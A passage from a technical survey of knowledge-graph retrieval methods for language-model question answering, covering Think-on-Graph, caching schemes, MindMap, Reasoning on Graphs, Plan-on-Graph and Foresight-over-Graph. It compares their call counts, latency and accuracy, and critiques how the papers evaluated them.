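| Either system, pruning with BM25 or SentenceBERT | 4 | 4 |

Combining the prompts cuts the cost by more than half, since the instructions and worked examples are sent once per stage instead of three times. But it barely shortens the wait if the software already sends independent calls at the same time, because the search still takes 10 rounds. Reducing the number of rounds requires removing the model from pruning or leaving out a stage, as ToG-R does.

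### KGCache: storing graph lookups

Different questions often pass through the same entities, so a system that answers many questions repeats much of its work. *KGCache* (Stanic, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) stores the results of graph queries in memory so that later questions can reuse them. The cache sits between the question-answering program and the database, and holds each entity's complete one-hop neighbourhood, meaning every triple that enters or leaves the entity. It stores the triples before the model prunes them, so the same neighbourhood can serve questions that would lead the model to keep different triples.

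Think-on-Graph could reuse many of its database results. On the test questions, 62% of its entity visits for WebQSP and 67% for CWQ involved an entity that occurred more than once. A cache with room for 1,000 entities cannot serve all of these visits, partly because the first visit to each entity has to go to the database. A cache of this size that discarded the least-used entity when full answered 34.8% of requests on WebQSP and 38.6% on CWQ.

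Stanic and colleagues built two caches. The neighbourhood cache reduces only graph queries, while a separate "semantic-context cache" can avoid model calls. They are therefore right to say in the introduction that caching reduces both model calls and graph traversals, and in the results that caching neighbourhoods leaves the sequence of model calls unchanged.

The neighbourhood cache made graph retrieval up to 1.91 times faster, but saved little time overall. Over 400 CWQ questions, total retrieval time fell from 57.6 seconds to 30.2, a saving of about 0.07 seconds per question. Think-on-Graph made five to seven model calls per question in these experiments, so if each call took one second, the cache would shorten the total wait by about 1%. Queries were already fast because the databases ran locally and held only the parts of Freebase relevant to the test questions. Stanic and colleagues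 expect larger benefits with a full-sized or remote graph, where each query takes longer.

The semantic-context cache stores each past question with the facts the search found for it. When a new question arrives, the system compares it with the stored questions. If the closest one is similar enough, the system reuses its facts and skips the search, including all the pruning calls and checks. It still calls the model once to answer the new question from those facts.

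Matched questions were answered up to 18 times faster than with a normal search, but matches were rare. With Think-on-Graph, at most 8.2% of WebQSP questions and 2.5% of CWQ questions had a match, and the largest overall speed-up was 1.08 times. Even if matched questions took no time, an 8.2% match rate would limit the overall speed-up to 1.09 times. The average number of model calls would fall only slightly, from six to about 5.6. A public service might do better because its users repeat popular questions, while no question in these test sets appears twice.

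Looser matching finds more reusable facts but also more wrong ones. A question about Austria's head of government can look much like one about Australia's. With strict thresholds, F1 stayed within 1.2 points of the score without a cache. When Stanic and colleagues lowered the similarity threshold from 0.90 to 0.50 in a test on 400 questions, Think-on-Graph's F1 dropped from 57.8 to 52.8. They had told the models to answer only from the graph, so that answers from memory would not mask bad matches.

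*CacheRAG* (Sun and Chen, 2026) stores successful plans for retrieving information from a knowledge graph, such as going from a film to its director and then to the director's other films. When the model plans a new search, the prompt includes a varied selection of these plans as worked examples. The cache is meant to improve answers rather than speed, and the model still has to write a plan for every question.

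### SubGCache: sharing the work of reading a prompt

Questions can share some of the work done in even a single model call. Before a language model writes the first word of a reply, it processes the whole prompt and computes keys and values for each token, which are intermediate results it uses to write the reply. Software can store these in a KV cache and reuse them when another prompt starts with the same text.

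Each token's values depend on everything before it, so ordinary prefix caching works only as far as two prompts are identical from the beginning. *CacheClip* (2025) notes that in document retrieval it usually helps with no more than the first retrieved passage. Graph evidence is especially hard to cache this way. *FuseRAG* (2026) points out that the structure of the retrieved graph and the order in which software writes it out both vary, so two prompts with many facts in common may still begin differently.

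*SubGCache* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by giving similar questions exactly the same evidence. The system retrieves a subgraph for each question in a batch, groups the questions whose subgraphs are most alike, and merges each group's subgraphs into one that contains all their nodes and edges. The model processes the merged subgraph once, at the start of the prompt, and the system stores the resulting keys and values. Each question then needs new computation only for its own words and its answer. The system clears the cache before starting the next group.

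Zhu and colleagues tested this on G-Retriever and GRAG, two systems that retrieve a subgraph once and then ask the model for an answer. The largest speedup was for G-Retriever with Llama-2-7B on questions about the objects in a scene, where the average time to the first token fell from 938 milliseconds to 141, a factor of 6.68. The speedup was much smaller for GRAG with Llama-3.2-3B on an academic graph, where the time fell from 187 milliseconds to 124.

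Merging can change the answers because each question now comes with facts retrieved for similar questions, some helpful and some distracting. In the main tests, accuracy changed by between −1 and +9 points. Each batch had 100 questions, so a one-point loss is a single question and means little. The larger gains suggest that the original retrieval sometimes missed facts that were retrieved for a similar question.

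SubGCache does not reduce the number of model calls. It also requires the questions to arrive together, as when a researcher submits a long list of queries about a publication database, and the operator must control the software that runs the model in order to store and reload the keys and values.

Think-on-Graph is a poor fit for merged subgraphs because its evidence changes with every step, but its prompts suit ordinary prefix caching quite well. Every relation-pruning prompt starts with the same instructions and worked examples, followed by the question, then the entity and its relations. A server could therefore cache the instructions and examples for all users, and the question for the calls within one search. Each call would start sooner, but a full search would still need 22 calls in at least 10 rounds.

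## MindMap: subgraphs gathered first, then merged by the model

Think-on-Graph needs many calls because the model has to choose each step before software can look up the next. MindMap (Wen, Wang and Sun, 2023) leaves the search to software, which gathers small pieces of the graph around the entities in the question. The language model then puts these pieces into words, combines them and answers. Wen and colleagues tested MindMap only on medical questions.

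### From three symptoms to a diagnosis

Suppose a patient describes fatigue, a swollen abdomen and yellow eyes, and asks what the illness is and which tests to have. Wen and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a patient mentions "jaundice in my eyes" and is diagnosed with cirrhosis, a scarring of the liver. The triples below are simplified illustrations.

The model first extracts the medical terms from the question. The prompt contains two worked examples, a patient's question and a doctor's reply, each followed by a list of its medical terms. For this patient, the model might return "fatigue", "swollen abdomen" and "yellow eyes".

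The graph may use different names from the extracted terms, so MindMap matches them by meaning. It uses BERT to compute an embedding (a list of numbers) for each term and each entity in the graph, then links each term to the entity with the most similar embedding. It can therefore link "yellow eyes" to a node named "jaundice". But it links every term to some entity, even if the graph contains nothing suitable.

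Path-based exploration looks for connections between the matched entities. The software starts from one of them, say fatigue, and searches up to k hops away for any of the others. Two symptoms of the same disease are two hops apart:

- (cirrhosis, has symptom, fatigue)
- (cirrhosis, has symptom, jaundice)

The software searches for a route from jaundice to the swollen abdomen. If it cannot reach another entity within k hops, it stores the path so far and starts again from one of the remaining entities. The finished paths tend to run through diseases the symptoms have in common, which are the likely diagnoses.

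This method suits questions that name several entities. In the Arthur Miller example, a path search between Miller and Lucian would find Shakespeare without calling the model. But path-based exploration doesn't help when a question has only one topic entity, such as Canberra, because there is no second entity to connect it to.

Neighbour-based exploration fills some of these gaps. The software collects every triple that contains a matched entity, checks which neighbours are related to the question, and collects the triples around those too. For the patient, this could lead from fatigue to cirrhosis and then to (cirrhosis, needs medical test, blood test). A path between two symptoms need not include a test, and Wen and colleagues found that paths alone did poorly on medication and test recommendations. For the Canberra question, the two rounds would reach Australia and then Anthony Albanese,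 but not his party, which is a third hop away.

A common symptom such as fatigue belongs to many diseases, so the software may collect more than the prompt can hold. It groups the pieces by starting entity and keeps a random sample of any group that is too large. This sampling could drop cirrhosis by chance, much as Think-on-Graph can lose a relevant neighbour when it samples a long list.

The model then converts the evidence into ordinary sentences. One prompt covers the paths, which the model labels "Path-based Evidence 1" and so on, and a second covers the neighbours. Wen and colleagues describe this step as merging the pieces into one "reasoning graph". But the prompts contain only instructions to convert each chain separately, so most of the merging has to happen in the last call.

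The final prompt contains an instruction to act as a doctor, the question, the evidence sentences, directions for reasoning over them and a worked example. The model returns a short answer, an explanation of its inferences and a "mind map" that joins the chains of reasoning into one graph. The map can combine triples from the knowledge graph with links the model learned in training. In the jaundice case, the model's answer identified cirrhosis and recommended a blood test, while the competing systems retrieved facts about eyes and missed the liver disease.

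### Four calls at any depth

MindMap's published prompts account for four model calls: one to extract entities, two to convert the evidence and one to answer. Searching more hops makes the graph queries slower and can lengthen the prompts, but it adds no calls. In Think-on-Graph, each extra step at a width of 3 can add seven calls.

The two conversion calls do not depend on each other, so MindMap can run them at the same time and finish in three rounds. If every call took one second, MindMap would take three seconds this way, or four if it made its calls one after another. A full Think-on-Graph search would take 10 seconds with parallel calls and 22 without.

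Assuming that every call takes the same time favors MindMap, because its replies are long. A pruning call in Think-on-Graph returns a few scores, whereas MindMap's conversion calls rewrite all the evidence and its last call produces an answer, an explanation and a map. At 50 tokens a second, a 500-token final reply takes 10 seconds, as long as ten one-second calls. Wen and colleagues report token counts but not waiting times.

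The four prompts may not account for every model call, because the paper does not explain how the software decides whether a neighbour is related to the question. A text-similarity program could do this without a model call. If the language model does it, the total rises to five calls with all the neighbours in one prompt, and much higher with a separate prompt for each.

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning on Efficient Knowledge Paths*, describe a similar system, RoK, which puts all the neighbouring triples into one prompt. They criticise MindMap for calling the model repeatedly to select paths, but in MindMap's published design, software finds the paths. They say that RoK needs only three calls, yet their appendix contains four prompts, for drafting an answer, extracting entities from the draft, filtering the neighbours and writing the final answer. By that count, the two systems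 need about the same number of calls.

MindMap depends on the entities found at the start, a weakness that RoK's draft answer addresses. Unlike Think-on-Graph, MindMap cannot search the graph further if the evidence is insufficient. Jiang and colleagues found that its performance fell sharply when it could not extract entities from the question or match them to the graph. A draft answer mentions more medical terms than the patient did, so it provides more starting points and can be useful even if it is incorrect.

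Long inputs cause more trouble for Think-on-Graph, which calls the model in a loop, than for MindMap. In *medIKAL*, Jia, Duan and colleagues (2024) tested both methods with Qwen-7B on diagnoses from Chinese medical records. MindMap had an F1 of 36.29, compared with 31.79 for Think-on-Graph and 35.48 for Qwen-7B alone.

MindMap also requires a one-time setup before the first question. In their code's instructions, Wen and colleagues warn that loading their larger graph into an online database takes about two days.

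MindMap gathers its evidence only once, so it would count as single-pass grounding without the two calls that convert the evidence chains into sentences. Wen and colleagues never tested the system without these calls. The conversion may not help, since Think-on-Graph did no better with sentences than with bare triples in Sun and colleagues' tests of prompt formats. Putting the chains straight into MindMap's final prompt would reduce the number of calls from four to two.

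### The 2023 experiments

Wen and colleagues used three question sets and built two graphs to go with them.

| Question set | Questions | Material | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenMedGPT-5k | 714 | English consultations generated with GPT-3.5 | English, 1,122 entities and 5,802 triples |
| CMCQA | 468 | Chinese conversations between patients and doctors, each condensed into one question and answer | Chinese, 62,282 entities and 506,490 triples |
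| ExplainCPE | 400 | Five-option questions from China's licensing exam for pharmacists | The same Chinese graph |

MindMap ran on GPT-3.5. The paper compared it with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 without a graph, and with three simpler retrieval systems that also used GPT-3.5. Two of these searched documents, one with BM25 and the other with embeddings. The third, the graph retriever, matched entities as MindMap did, found the shortest path between each pair and put the paths in the prompt. It appears to need only two calls, one for the entities and one for the answer, so it is the closest the paper comes to testing single-pass grounding. On GenMedGPT-5k, the paper also compared MindMap with tree-of-thought prompting, in which the model explores several lines of reasoning without outside facts.

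All the retrieval systems had access to the same knowledge, so the comparison between them was fair in that respect. The researchers made the documents by turning the graph's facts about each disease into text, producing 99 in English and 8,808 in Chinese.

The comparison with GPT-4 on GenMedGPT-5k was less even. The reference answers come from a disease database, and the English graph comes from disease data released by the same project, ChatDoctor. MindMap could therefore look up facts very close to those behind the reference answers, while GPT-4 had to rely on what it learned in training. The result shows that having the right source helps, but it is weak evidence of how well either system would diagnose real patients.

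### Judging answers to patients

These are the results on GenMedGPT-5k. A lower rank is better, and a higher number is better in the other two columns.

| System | BERTScore F1 | Average rank from GPT-4 | "Hallucination" score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindMap | 0.795 | 1.87 | 0.607 |
| Document retrieval, embeddings | 0.786 | 3.12 | 0.589 |
| Graph retriever | 0.787 | 3.42 | 0.587 |
| Document retrieval, BM25 | 0.783 | 3.55 | 0.583 |
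| GPT-4 alone | 0.779 | 4.18 | 0.558 |
| GPT-3.5 alone | 0.780 | 4.86 | 0.556 |
| Tree-of-thought | 0.755 | not ranked | 0.548 |

BERTScore, which measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the reference in meaning, differs little between the systems. MindMap's lead over GPT-3.5 on its own is 0.015. On CMCQA, GPT-3.5 on its own had the highest score, with all six systems within 0.004 of each other. Wen and colleagues suggest that medical replies get similar scores because they share a tone. An answer that names the wrong disease can still resemble the reference if both have the same polite opening and the same advice to have tests.

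The differences were much larger when Wen and colleagues had GPT-4 rank the answers against the reference. MindMap's average rank among six systems was 1.87 on GenMedGPT-5k. But on CMCQA it was 2.3, the same as the graph retriever's, so the extra calls made no difference to its average rank there.

The researchers also had GPT-4 compare answers in pairs. On GenMedGPT-5k, it preferred MindMap to GPT-4 alone for overall factual correctness in 76% of cases and for the diagnosis in 73%. Against the graph retriever, the figures were 74% and 67%. The results on CMCQA were closer. For the diagnosis, MindMap won 28% of its comparisons with GPT-4 alone, lost 25% and tied the rest. Its lead was clearer on drug recommendations, where it won 44% and lost 26%.

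One pairwise result is hard to believe. MindMap won 100% of the comparisons for "diversity and integrity" against all five systems for which the paper gives a figure. For this criterion, GPT-4 was asked only which output is better "according to the result in reference output", with no mention of diversity or integrity. A perfect record across hundreds of questions suggests that GPT-4 was responding to something all MindMap's answers had in common, perhaps their length or layout.

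The perfect scores also inflate the paper's averages. MindMap won 83% of its comparisons with GPT-4 alone across all four criteria. Without the criterion that had perfect scores, the average is 77%, which is still a large lead. If GPT-4 tends to favour its own writing, that bias would have worked against MindMap here. But the researchers report no check with the two answers in reverse order, which would show whether the judge favoured whichever came first.

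In one case, the reference diagnosis was atrophic vaginitis, which results from low oestrogen. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred MindMap's answer, "vaginal atrophy", to one that mentioned vaginitis in general, because MindMap's was more specific. Wen and colleagues also use this case to show that the model can merge "vaginitis" and "atrophic vaginitis" as one concept, though merging them would remove the distinction that made GPT-4 prefer MindMap's answer. The question is also a poor test of the whole pipeline because it appears almost word for word as a worked example in the entity-extraction prompt. The model had already seen the correct entities there.

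### A hallucination score on which higher is better

The third measure has a misleading name, because a higher score means less hallucination by Wen and colleagues' definition. They trained a model to pick out medical keywords, applied it to each answer and to the reference, and calculated how similar the two lists were. They used tf-idf similarity, which gives more weight to rare words than to common ones. MindMap's 0.607 is the highest score in the table and therefore the best, but the paper confusingly describes MindMap as having "low hallucination scores".

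The measure shows how well an answer agrees with the reference, not whether it is true. If the reference for the patient with yellow eyes lists a blood test and an answer recommends a liver ultrasound, the score falls even if the ultrasound is good advice. Omissions also lower the score, although they are not hallucinations.

The references are sometimes odd. For the patient with atrophic vaginitis, the reference recommends a pelvic exam, a smear test and a urine test, but also a mammogram, a rectal examination and a full skin check. A doctor who ordered only the first three would match fewer keywords than a system that copied the whole list from the graph. Systems with access to the database's vocabulary can therefore score higher on this measure without being more medically accurate.

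Jiang and colleagues ran MindMap on 516 of the GenMedGPT-5k questions and used a more direct measure, counting how often the answers contained the correct diseases, drugs and tests. MindMap scored 75.5%, document retrieval with embeddings 73.2% and GPT-3.5 alone 52.6%. Access to the facts accounts for nearly all of the improvement on this measure, and MindMap's way of presenting them adds about two points. GPT-4's rankings favor MindMap much more strongly in the same kind of comparison.

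### Paths alone and neighbours alone

Wen and colleagues tested versions of MindMap that used only one kind of evidence. The table shows their results on GenMedGPT-5k and the average number of tokens each version used.

| Version | Tokens | BERTScore precision | BERTScore recall | BERTScore F1 | "Hallucination" score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paths only | 1,028 | 0.631 | 0.789 | 0.700 | 0.385 |
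| Neighbours only | 1,236 | 0.639 | 0.793 | 0.707 | 0.389 |
| Both | 1,431 | 0.794 | 0.799 | 0.796 | 0.589 |

The full system used 39% more tokens than the version with paths only and 16% more than the version with neighbours only. Wen and colleagues conclude that combining both kinds of evidence is important for reducing hallucinations. They also call neighbours more effective than paths for factual accuracy, but the hallucination scores differ by only 0.004.

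The drop is so large that the experiment is hard to interpret. Both reduced versions scored far below GPT-3.5 with no graph, which had a BERTScore F1 of 0.780 and a hallucination score of 0.556. A system with half of the evidence should not normally do worse than one with none, especially when the graph matches the questions this well.

The reduced versions lost about 0.16 in precision and almost nothing in recall, possibly because their answers took a different form. Answers with a lot of text that the reference lacks would produce this pattern. If the reduced versions also changed the length or layout of the replies, the table exaggerates the benefit of using both kinds of evidence.

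### When the graph does not fit the questions

ExplainCPE gives the clearest results because each question has one correct option, so scoring doesn't require a judge. It was also meant to be a hard test of retrieval. The Chinese graph covers the exam's subjects poorly, and much of what the software finds is irrelevant or unhelpful.

| System | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Failed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
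| GPT-4 alone | 72.0 | 27.7 | 0.2 |
| MindMap | 61.7 | 37.7 | 0.5 |
| Document retrieval, embeddings | 54.2 | 45.2 | 0.5 |
| MindMap without the own-knowledge instruction | 53.5 | 46.0 | 0.5 |
| GPT-3.5 alone | 52.2 | 47.2 | 0.5 |
| Document retrieval, BM25 | 50.0 | 44.2 | 5.7 |
| Graph retriever | 42.0 | 44.0 | 14.0 |

The graph retriever scored ten points lower than the same model with no graph. Part of the loss came from the 14% of questions to which it gave no valid response. But it was right on only 49% of the questions it did answer, so the irrelevant facts seem to have misled the model as well.

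MindMap used the same graph and beat GPT-3.5 alone by 9.5 points, or 38 questions out of 400. Most of that gain depends on one instruction in the prompt, "combine with the knowledge you already have". Without it, accuracy fell by 8.2 points to 53.5%, only five more correct answers than GPT-3.5 alone and slightly below document retrieval with embeddings.

This result weakens the case for MindMap's more elaborate steps. The prompt that Wen and colleagues print for the document-retrieval systems lacks this line, and they report no test of a simpler system with it. The same instruction might have recovered much of the graph retriever's loss without any extra calls. But MindMap without the line still beat the graph retriever by 11.5 points, so something else in its design also helped, such as the neighbouring facts or the instructions for reasoning.

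The instruction did not fully protect the model from bad evidence. Wen and colleagues looked at questions that GPT-3.5 alone had answered correctly and the graph retriever had not. MindMap recovered the correct answer on 55% of them, but on the other 45% the user would have been better off without the graph.

On the exam questions, GPT-4 alone beat GPT-3.5 with MindMap by more than ten points. Wen and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may have seen the questions in training, but they offer no evidence, and GPT-4 was already a much stronger model than GPT-3.5. The abstract of their first version, from August 2023, claimed that GPT-3.5 with MindMap outperformed GPT-4 "consistently". The exam results contradict this claim, and it is absent from the abstract of the version published at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, in 2024. They report no results for MindMap on GPT-4, so the paper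 doesn't show how much a stronger model would have gained from the same evidence.

GPT-4 ranked the written explanations on ExplainCPE almost equally, at 2.98 for MindMap, 3.01 for GPT-4 alone and 3.04 for GPT-3.5 alone. MindMap's explanations also had the lowest BERTScore of the six systems. Its advantage over GPT-3.5 on this exam was therefore in choosing the right option, and there was little sign that it explained its choices better.

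A better graph can matter more than the instruction did. *A Pilot Empirical Study on When and How to Use Knowledge Graphs* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested MindMap on ExplainCPE with the model Qwen1.5-7B. The model scored 60.1% unaided, 56.9% using MindMap with the poorly matched graph, and 70.7% using MindMap with a graph made for the exam.

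## Systems that plan first or search in fewer rounds

MindMap saves calls by leaving the search to software, but it gathers evidence only once, so it cannot go back for a fact it missed. Several later systems let the model guide more of the search than MindMap does, while using fewer calls than Think-on-Graph. Reasoning on Graphs has a trained model write out the whole route in advance. Plan-on-Graph keeps the step-by-step search but narrows it and lets the model backtrack. Foresight-over-Graph uses a small trained network to search several hops before the language model reads any of the graph.

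### Reasoning on Graphs: the route comes first

In Think-on-Graph, the model chooses a relation after reading the list of relations at the current entity. *Reasoning on Graphs* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2023) has the model name the relations before it sees any of the graph. For the Canberra question, a good plan would be "capital of", then "prime minister". Software starts at Canberra, follows those relations in order and collects every path that fits. The model then receives the question with these paths and writes the answer.

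This design, known as RoG, makes one call to plan and one to answer, however many hops the question needs. It removes all of Think-on-Graph's pruning calls and sufficiency checks. Luo and colleagues don't report the number of calls, but their use of two prompts implies it.

The planning call produces three plans. As the model writes, the software keeps the three most probable sequences of relation names. This is also a beam search, but it runs over the words of a reply and needs no graph queries. All the paths found with the three plans go into the answering prompt, so the model can still answer correctly if one plan is bad.

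An untrained model would be poor at this because it doesn't know what a particular graph calls its relations. Luo and colleagues therefore fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on questions with known answers. For each question, software found the shortest paths in the graph from the topic entity to the answer, and the relations on those paths became the plans to imitate. The training minimises

L = −(1/|Z*|) × Σ log P(z | q), summed over every plan z in Z*,

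where q is the question, Z* is the set of shortest relation paths and P(z | q) is the probability that the model gives to plan z. That probability is the product of the probabilities of the individual relations, each given the question and the relations before it. The planner therefore takes its earlier steps into account, unlike Think-on-Graph's pruning prompts.

The training data contained 216,006 planning examples and 30,465 answering examples, and training took 38 hours on two A100 graphics processors.

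A shortest path can reach the right answer through a relation that has nothing to do with the question. If the graph also recorded that Albanese lives in Canberra, the shortest path between them would be a single "residence" relation, and the training would reward a plan that returns everyone who lives in the city.

### What a fixed plan misses

If a plan names a relation that the graph lacks at that point, the search returns nothing for that plan, and RoG has no later call in which to try another. A plan can also retrieve facts that don't answer the question. For "where did edgar allan poe died?", the three plans were his place of death, cause of death and place of birth, so the model has to pick out the place of death when it answers.

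Luo and colleagues tested the plans alone by skipping the answering call and returning every entity at the end of a planned path. On WebQSP, this found 80% of the right answers, and 47% of the returned entities were right. On CWQ, it found 68%, and only 19% of the returned entities were right. The answering call filtered out many wrong entities, raising F1 on CWQ from 22.3 to 56.2, but it could not use the graph to recover answers that the plans had missed.

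RoG's F1 on CWQ fell from 62.9 on one-hop questions to 58.5 on two-hop questions and 37.8 on those with three or more hops. Planning still helped with the longest questions, where F1 without it was 23.3.

Luo and colleagues also tried random plans and concluded that these are worse than no plan, but their results support this only on WebQSP, where F1 was 35.2 with random plans and 49.7 with none. On CWQ, F1 was slightly higher with random plans (37.6) than with none (33.8).

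RoG scored 85.7 on WebQSP and 62.6 on CWQ in Hits@1. Think-on-Graph with GPT-4, a much larger model, scored 82.6 and 67.6. But RoG was trained on thousands of questions from the same two datasets. When Luo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on the questions without giving it the graph, its score rose from 64.4 to 73.9 on WebQSP and from 34.6 to 53.5 on CWQ. About two-thirds of RoG's gain over the untrained model on CWQ therefore came from training on similar questions.

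A better comparison with Think-on-Graph comes from a test in which RoG's planner supplied the paths and an ordinary ChatGPT wrote the answers.

| System, with ChatGPT answering | WebQSP | CWQ |
|---|---|---|
| No graph | 66.8 | 39.9 |
| RoG's planner | 81.5 | 52.7 |
| Think-on-Graph | 76.2 | 57.1 |

Planning in advance took two calls and beat the step-by-step search by five points on the simpler questions, but lost by four on the harder ones. The two teams may have used different versions of ChatGPT, but the pattern makes sense because a planner can easily guess a short route without looking at the graph, but has more chances to name the wrong relation on a long one.

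The planner also has to learn each new graph's vocabulary of relations. Luo and colleagues adapted it to a film graph by training it for two more hours on 1,000 questions, and it scored 89.0 on three-hop questions. The move was easy because the film graph has only nine relations, compared with 7,058 in their portion of Freebase.

### Plan-on-Graph: a narrower search that can turn back

*Plan-on-Graph* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2024) keeps the step-by-step search but drops its fixed width. The paper gives the example of asking which Taylor Swift song won an American Music Award. A search of width 3 must narrow the songs to three before it reaches any awards. If "Blank Space" is not among them, the search misses the answer and cannot backtrack.

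Plan-on-Graph starts with a call that splits the question into sub-objectives, such as finding the songs and finding which of them won the award. Each round of the search then uses these prompts:

- A prompt for each current entity asks for "as few highly relevant relations as possible".
- Another asks for the smallest useful set of the entities that those relations lead to. If there are too many candidates, a small text-similarity model shortens the list first, where Think-on-Graph would take a random sample.
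- A memory prompt records what the system now knows about each sub-objective.
- An evaluation prompt asks for the answer if the evidence is sufficient.
- If it isn't, a reflection prompt asks whether to continue from the current entities or add earlier ones. When the model wants to go back, one more prompt asks which entities to return to.

Plan-on-Graph removes only one of Think-on-Graph's calls, the separate request for the final answer, which it merges with the sufficiency check. It adds calls for splitting the question, updating the memory and reflecting. By this count, a search that starts from one entity and succeeds in the first round takes five calls, compared with at most six for Think-on-Graph. Plan-on-Graph saves more calls in later rounds, when it may follow one or two branches where Think-on-Graph would follow three.

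Chen and colleagues illustrate the backtracking with a question about who governs the setting of the film *The Naked and the Dead*. The search started from two topic entities, the film and "President of Panama". From the film it found the location, Panama. From "President of Panama" the model chose only the "jurisdiction" relation, which led to no person. The memory contained the place but not who controlled it, so the model returned to "President of Panama", chose "office holders" and reached Juan Carlos Varela. Think-on-Graph continued along irrelevant paths and gave a wrong answer.

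The example is less impressive than it looks because the dataset's annotations supplied "President of Panama" as a topic entity. The question never mentions Panama or a president, so a system given only the question would have had to identify both the country and the office itself.

Plan-on-Graph's memory is most useful when a question has two conditions. One such question asks which genre of music favoured by Claude Debussy appears in the film *Suzanne Farrell: Elusive Muse*. Think-on-Graph answered "incidental music", which met only the condition about Debussy. Plan-on-Graph had recorded Debussy's genres before it explored the film, and correctly chose ballet.

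Removing each part in turn shows how much it contributed to accuracy with GPT-3.5.

| Version | CWQ | WebQSP | GrailQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 63.2 | 82.0 | 76.5 |
| No sub-objectives | 60.1 | 80.3 | 72.4 |
| No memory | 58.9 | 77.5 | 69.3 |
| No reflection | 59.4 | 78.1 | 70.5 |
| Fixed width | 61.3 | 80.2 | 73.8 |

The search turned back on 24% of CWQ questions and ended with a correct answer on 48% of those, or about 11.5% of all the questions. But removing reflection lowered the score by only 3.8 points, so the system would probably have answered most of that 11.5% correctly without turning back.

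Backtracking works only if the model notices an error. The memory prompt makes this harder because it encourages the model to add its own knowledge. If the model wrongly recalls who governs Panama, it can mark that sub-objective as complete and stop looking. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that models are often unsure whether they have enough information. Jeon, Cho and Shu (2026) add in *PPoGA* that Plan-on-Graph can correct a path but not a faulty plan, whereas their system can revise both.

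### Shorter replies account for most of the time saved

Chen and colleagues measured waiting times as well as calls. These are their averages per question.

| Question set | System | Model calls | Input tokens | Output tokens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWQ | Think-on-Graph | 22.6 | 8,183 | 1,486 | 96.5 |
| CWQ | Plan-on-Graph | 13.3 | 7,803 | 353 | 23.3 |
| WebQSP | Think-on-Graph | 15.9 | 6,031 | 988 | 63.1 |
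| WebQSP | Plan-on-Graph | 9.0 | 5,235 | 283 | 16.8 |
| GrailQA | Think-on-Graph | 11.1 | 4,066 | 775 | 50.2 |
| GrailQA | Plan-on-Graph | 6.5 | 3,373 | 203 | 11.5 |

On CWQ, Plan-on-Graph made 41% fewer calls, but its running time and output tokens both fell by 76%. In all six rows, the time was about 0.06 seconds per output token, so it depended almost entirely on how much text the model generated.

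Plan-on-Graph prompts the model for bare lists "without other information or notes", while Think-on-Graph's pruning prompts require a score for every candidate. Much of the speed-up may therefore come from shorter replies rather than from planning or backtracking. Chen and colleagues did not test Think-on-Graph with prompts for equally short replies, which would have separated the two effects.

Plan-on-Graph used only 16% fewer tokens in total on CWQ, because its prompts were longer. Output tokens usually cost more than input tokens, so the bill would fall by more than 16%, but by much less than the waiting time.

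Plan-on-Graph's advantage also depends on the baseline. Chen and colleagues used a depth of 4 in all their experiments, which raises Think-on-Graph's maximum to 29 calls and probably explains its high average of 22.6. Sun and colleagues, using their own settings, counted only 14.3 calls on CWQ, barely more than Plan-on-Graph's 13.3. The advantage is clearer on WebQSP (9.0 calls against 11.2) and GrailQA (6.5 against 10.4).

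Plan-on-Graph was also more accurate. With GPT-4, it scored 75.0 on CWQ, 87.3 on WebQSP and 84.7 on GrailQA, compared with 67.6, 82.6 and 81.4 for Think-on-Graph. Chen and colleagues left out ToG-R, a Think-on-Graph variant that had scored 69.5 on CWQ. Compared with that variant, Plan-on-Graph's lead on CWQ is 5.5 points instead of 7.4.

An outside test in September 2026 was much less favourable. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) compared adapted versions of Plan-on-Graph and Think-on-Graph 2.0 on a graph extracted automatically from documents. Plan-on-Graph made 22.1 planning calls per retrieval and Think-on-Graph 2.0 made 2.5. When users revealed their question gradually over a conversation, the totals were 47.5 and 6.9. Even with the extra calls, Plan-on-Graph's answers were not competitive. Extracted graphs are messier than Freebase, so this result is weak evidence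 of how the original system performs there. But it suggests that an adaptive search can make many calls when the graph has no clear stopping point.

### Foresight-over-Graph: look ahead, then prune

By turning back, the model corrects a bad choice it has already made. Often the choice was bad because the deciding fact lay further along the path, like the link between Shakespeare and Lucian in the Arthur Miller example. In *Plan-Answer-Refine-on-Graph*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) also criticise earlier systems for narrowing the search too soon.

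*Foresight-over-Graph* describes a system that explores several hops first and prunes afterwards. It works like this:

1. The language model splits the question into sub-questions.
2. Starting from the topic entities, a small trained network scores the triples around each entity from its text, the question and the sub-questions. The software keeps every triple that scores above 0.1 and expands up to three hops.
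3. Information then flows back from the far edge of this subgraph towards the topic entities, and the network scores every triple again.
4. The software keeps only triples that now score above 0.7 and shows them to the language model.
5. In a single reply, the model selects the triples worth remembering, gives an answer if it can, and writes new sub-questions if it can't. New sub-questions start another round.

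The backward flow in the third step is the main new idea. The network stores a list of numbers, h, for each entity, which begins as zeros. For a triple that links a farther entity to a nearer one, it computes a message

m = h_far + f(h_far, z),

where z is a numerical summary of the triple in light of the question and f is a small learned function. Each nearer entity adds a weighted sum of its incoming messages to its own h. The software updates the farthest entities first, so information can travel the whole way back.

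In the Miller case, the triple linking Shakespeare to Lucian would get a high score because it matches part of the question. Its message would change Shakespeare's h, and the triple linking Miller to Shakespeare would then score higher than the triples for Miller's other influences. A low threshold in the first pass keeps Shakespeare in the search long enough for this to happen.

The trained network replaces all of Think-on-Graph's pruning calls, and the sufficiency check and the answer share one call. A search of R rounds therefore takes about R + 1 model calls, regardless of the number of paths. The measured average of 2.8 calls on CWQ implies fewer than two rounds per question on average.

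The next table compares the three systems. The accuracy figures are for GPT-4, and the tokens are inputs and outputs together.

| Question set | System | Model calls | Tokens | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWQ | Think-on-Graph | 22.6 | 9,669 | 67.6 |
| CWQ | Plan-on-Graph | 13.3 | 8,156 | 75.0 |
| CWQ | Foresight-over-Graph | 2.8 | 3,757 | 78.4 |
| WebQSP | Think-on-Graph | 15.9 | 7,019 | 82.6 |
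| WebQSP | Plan-on-Graph | 9.0 | 5,518 | 87.3 |
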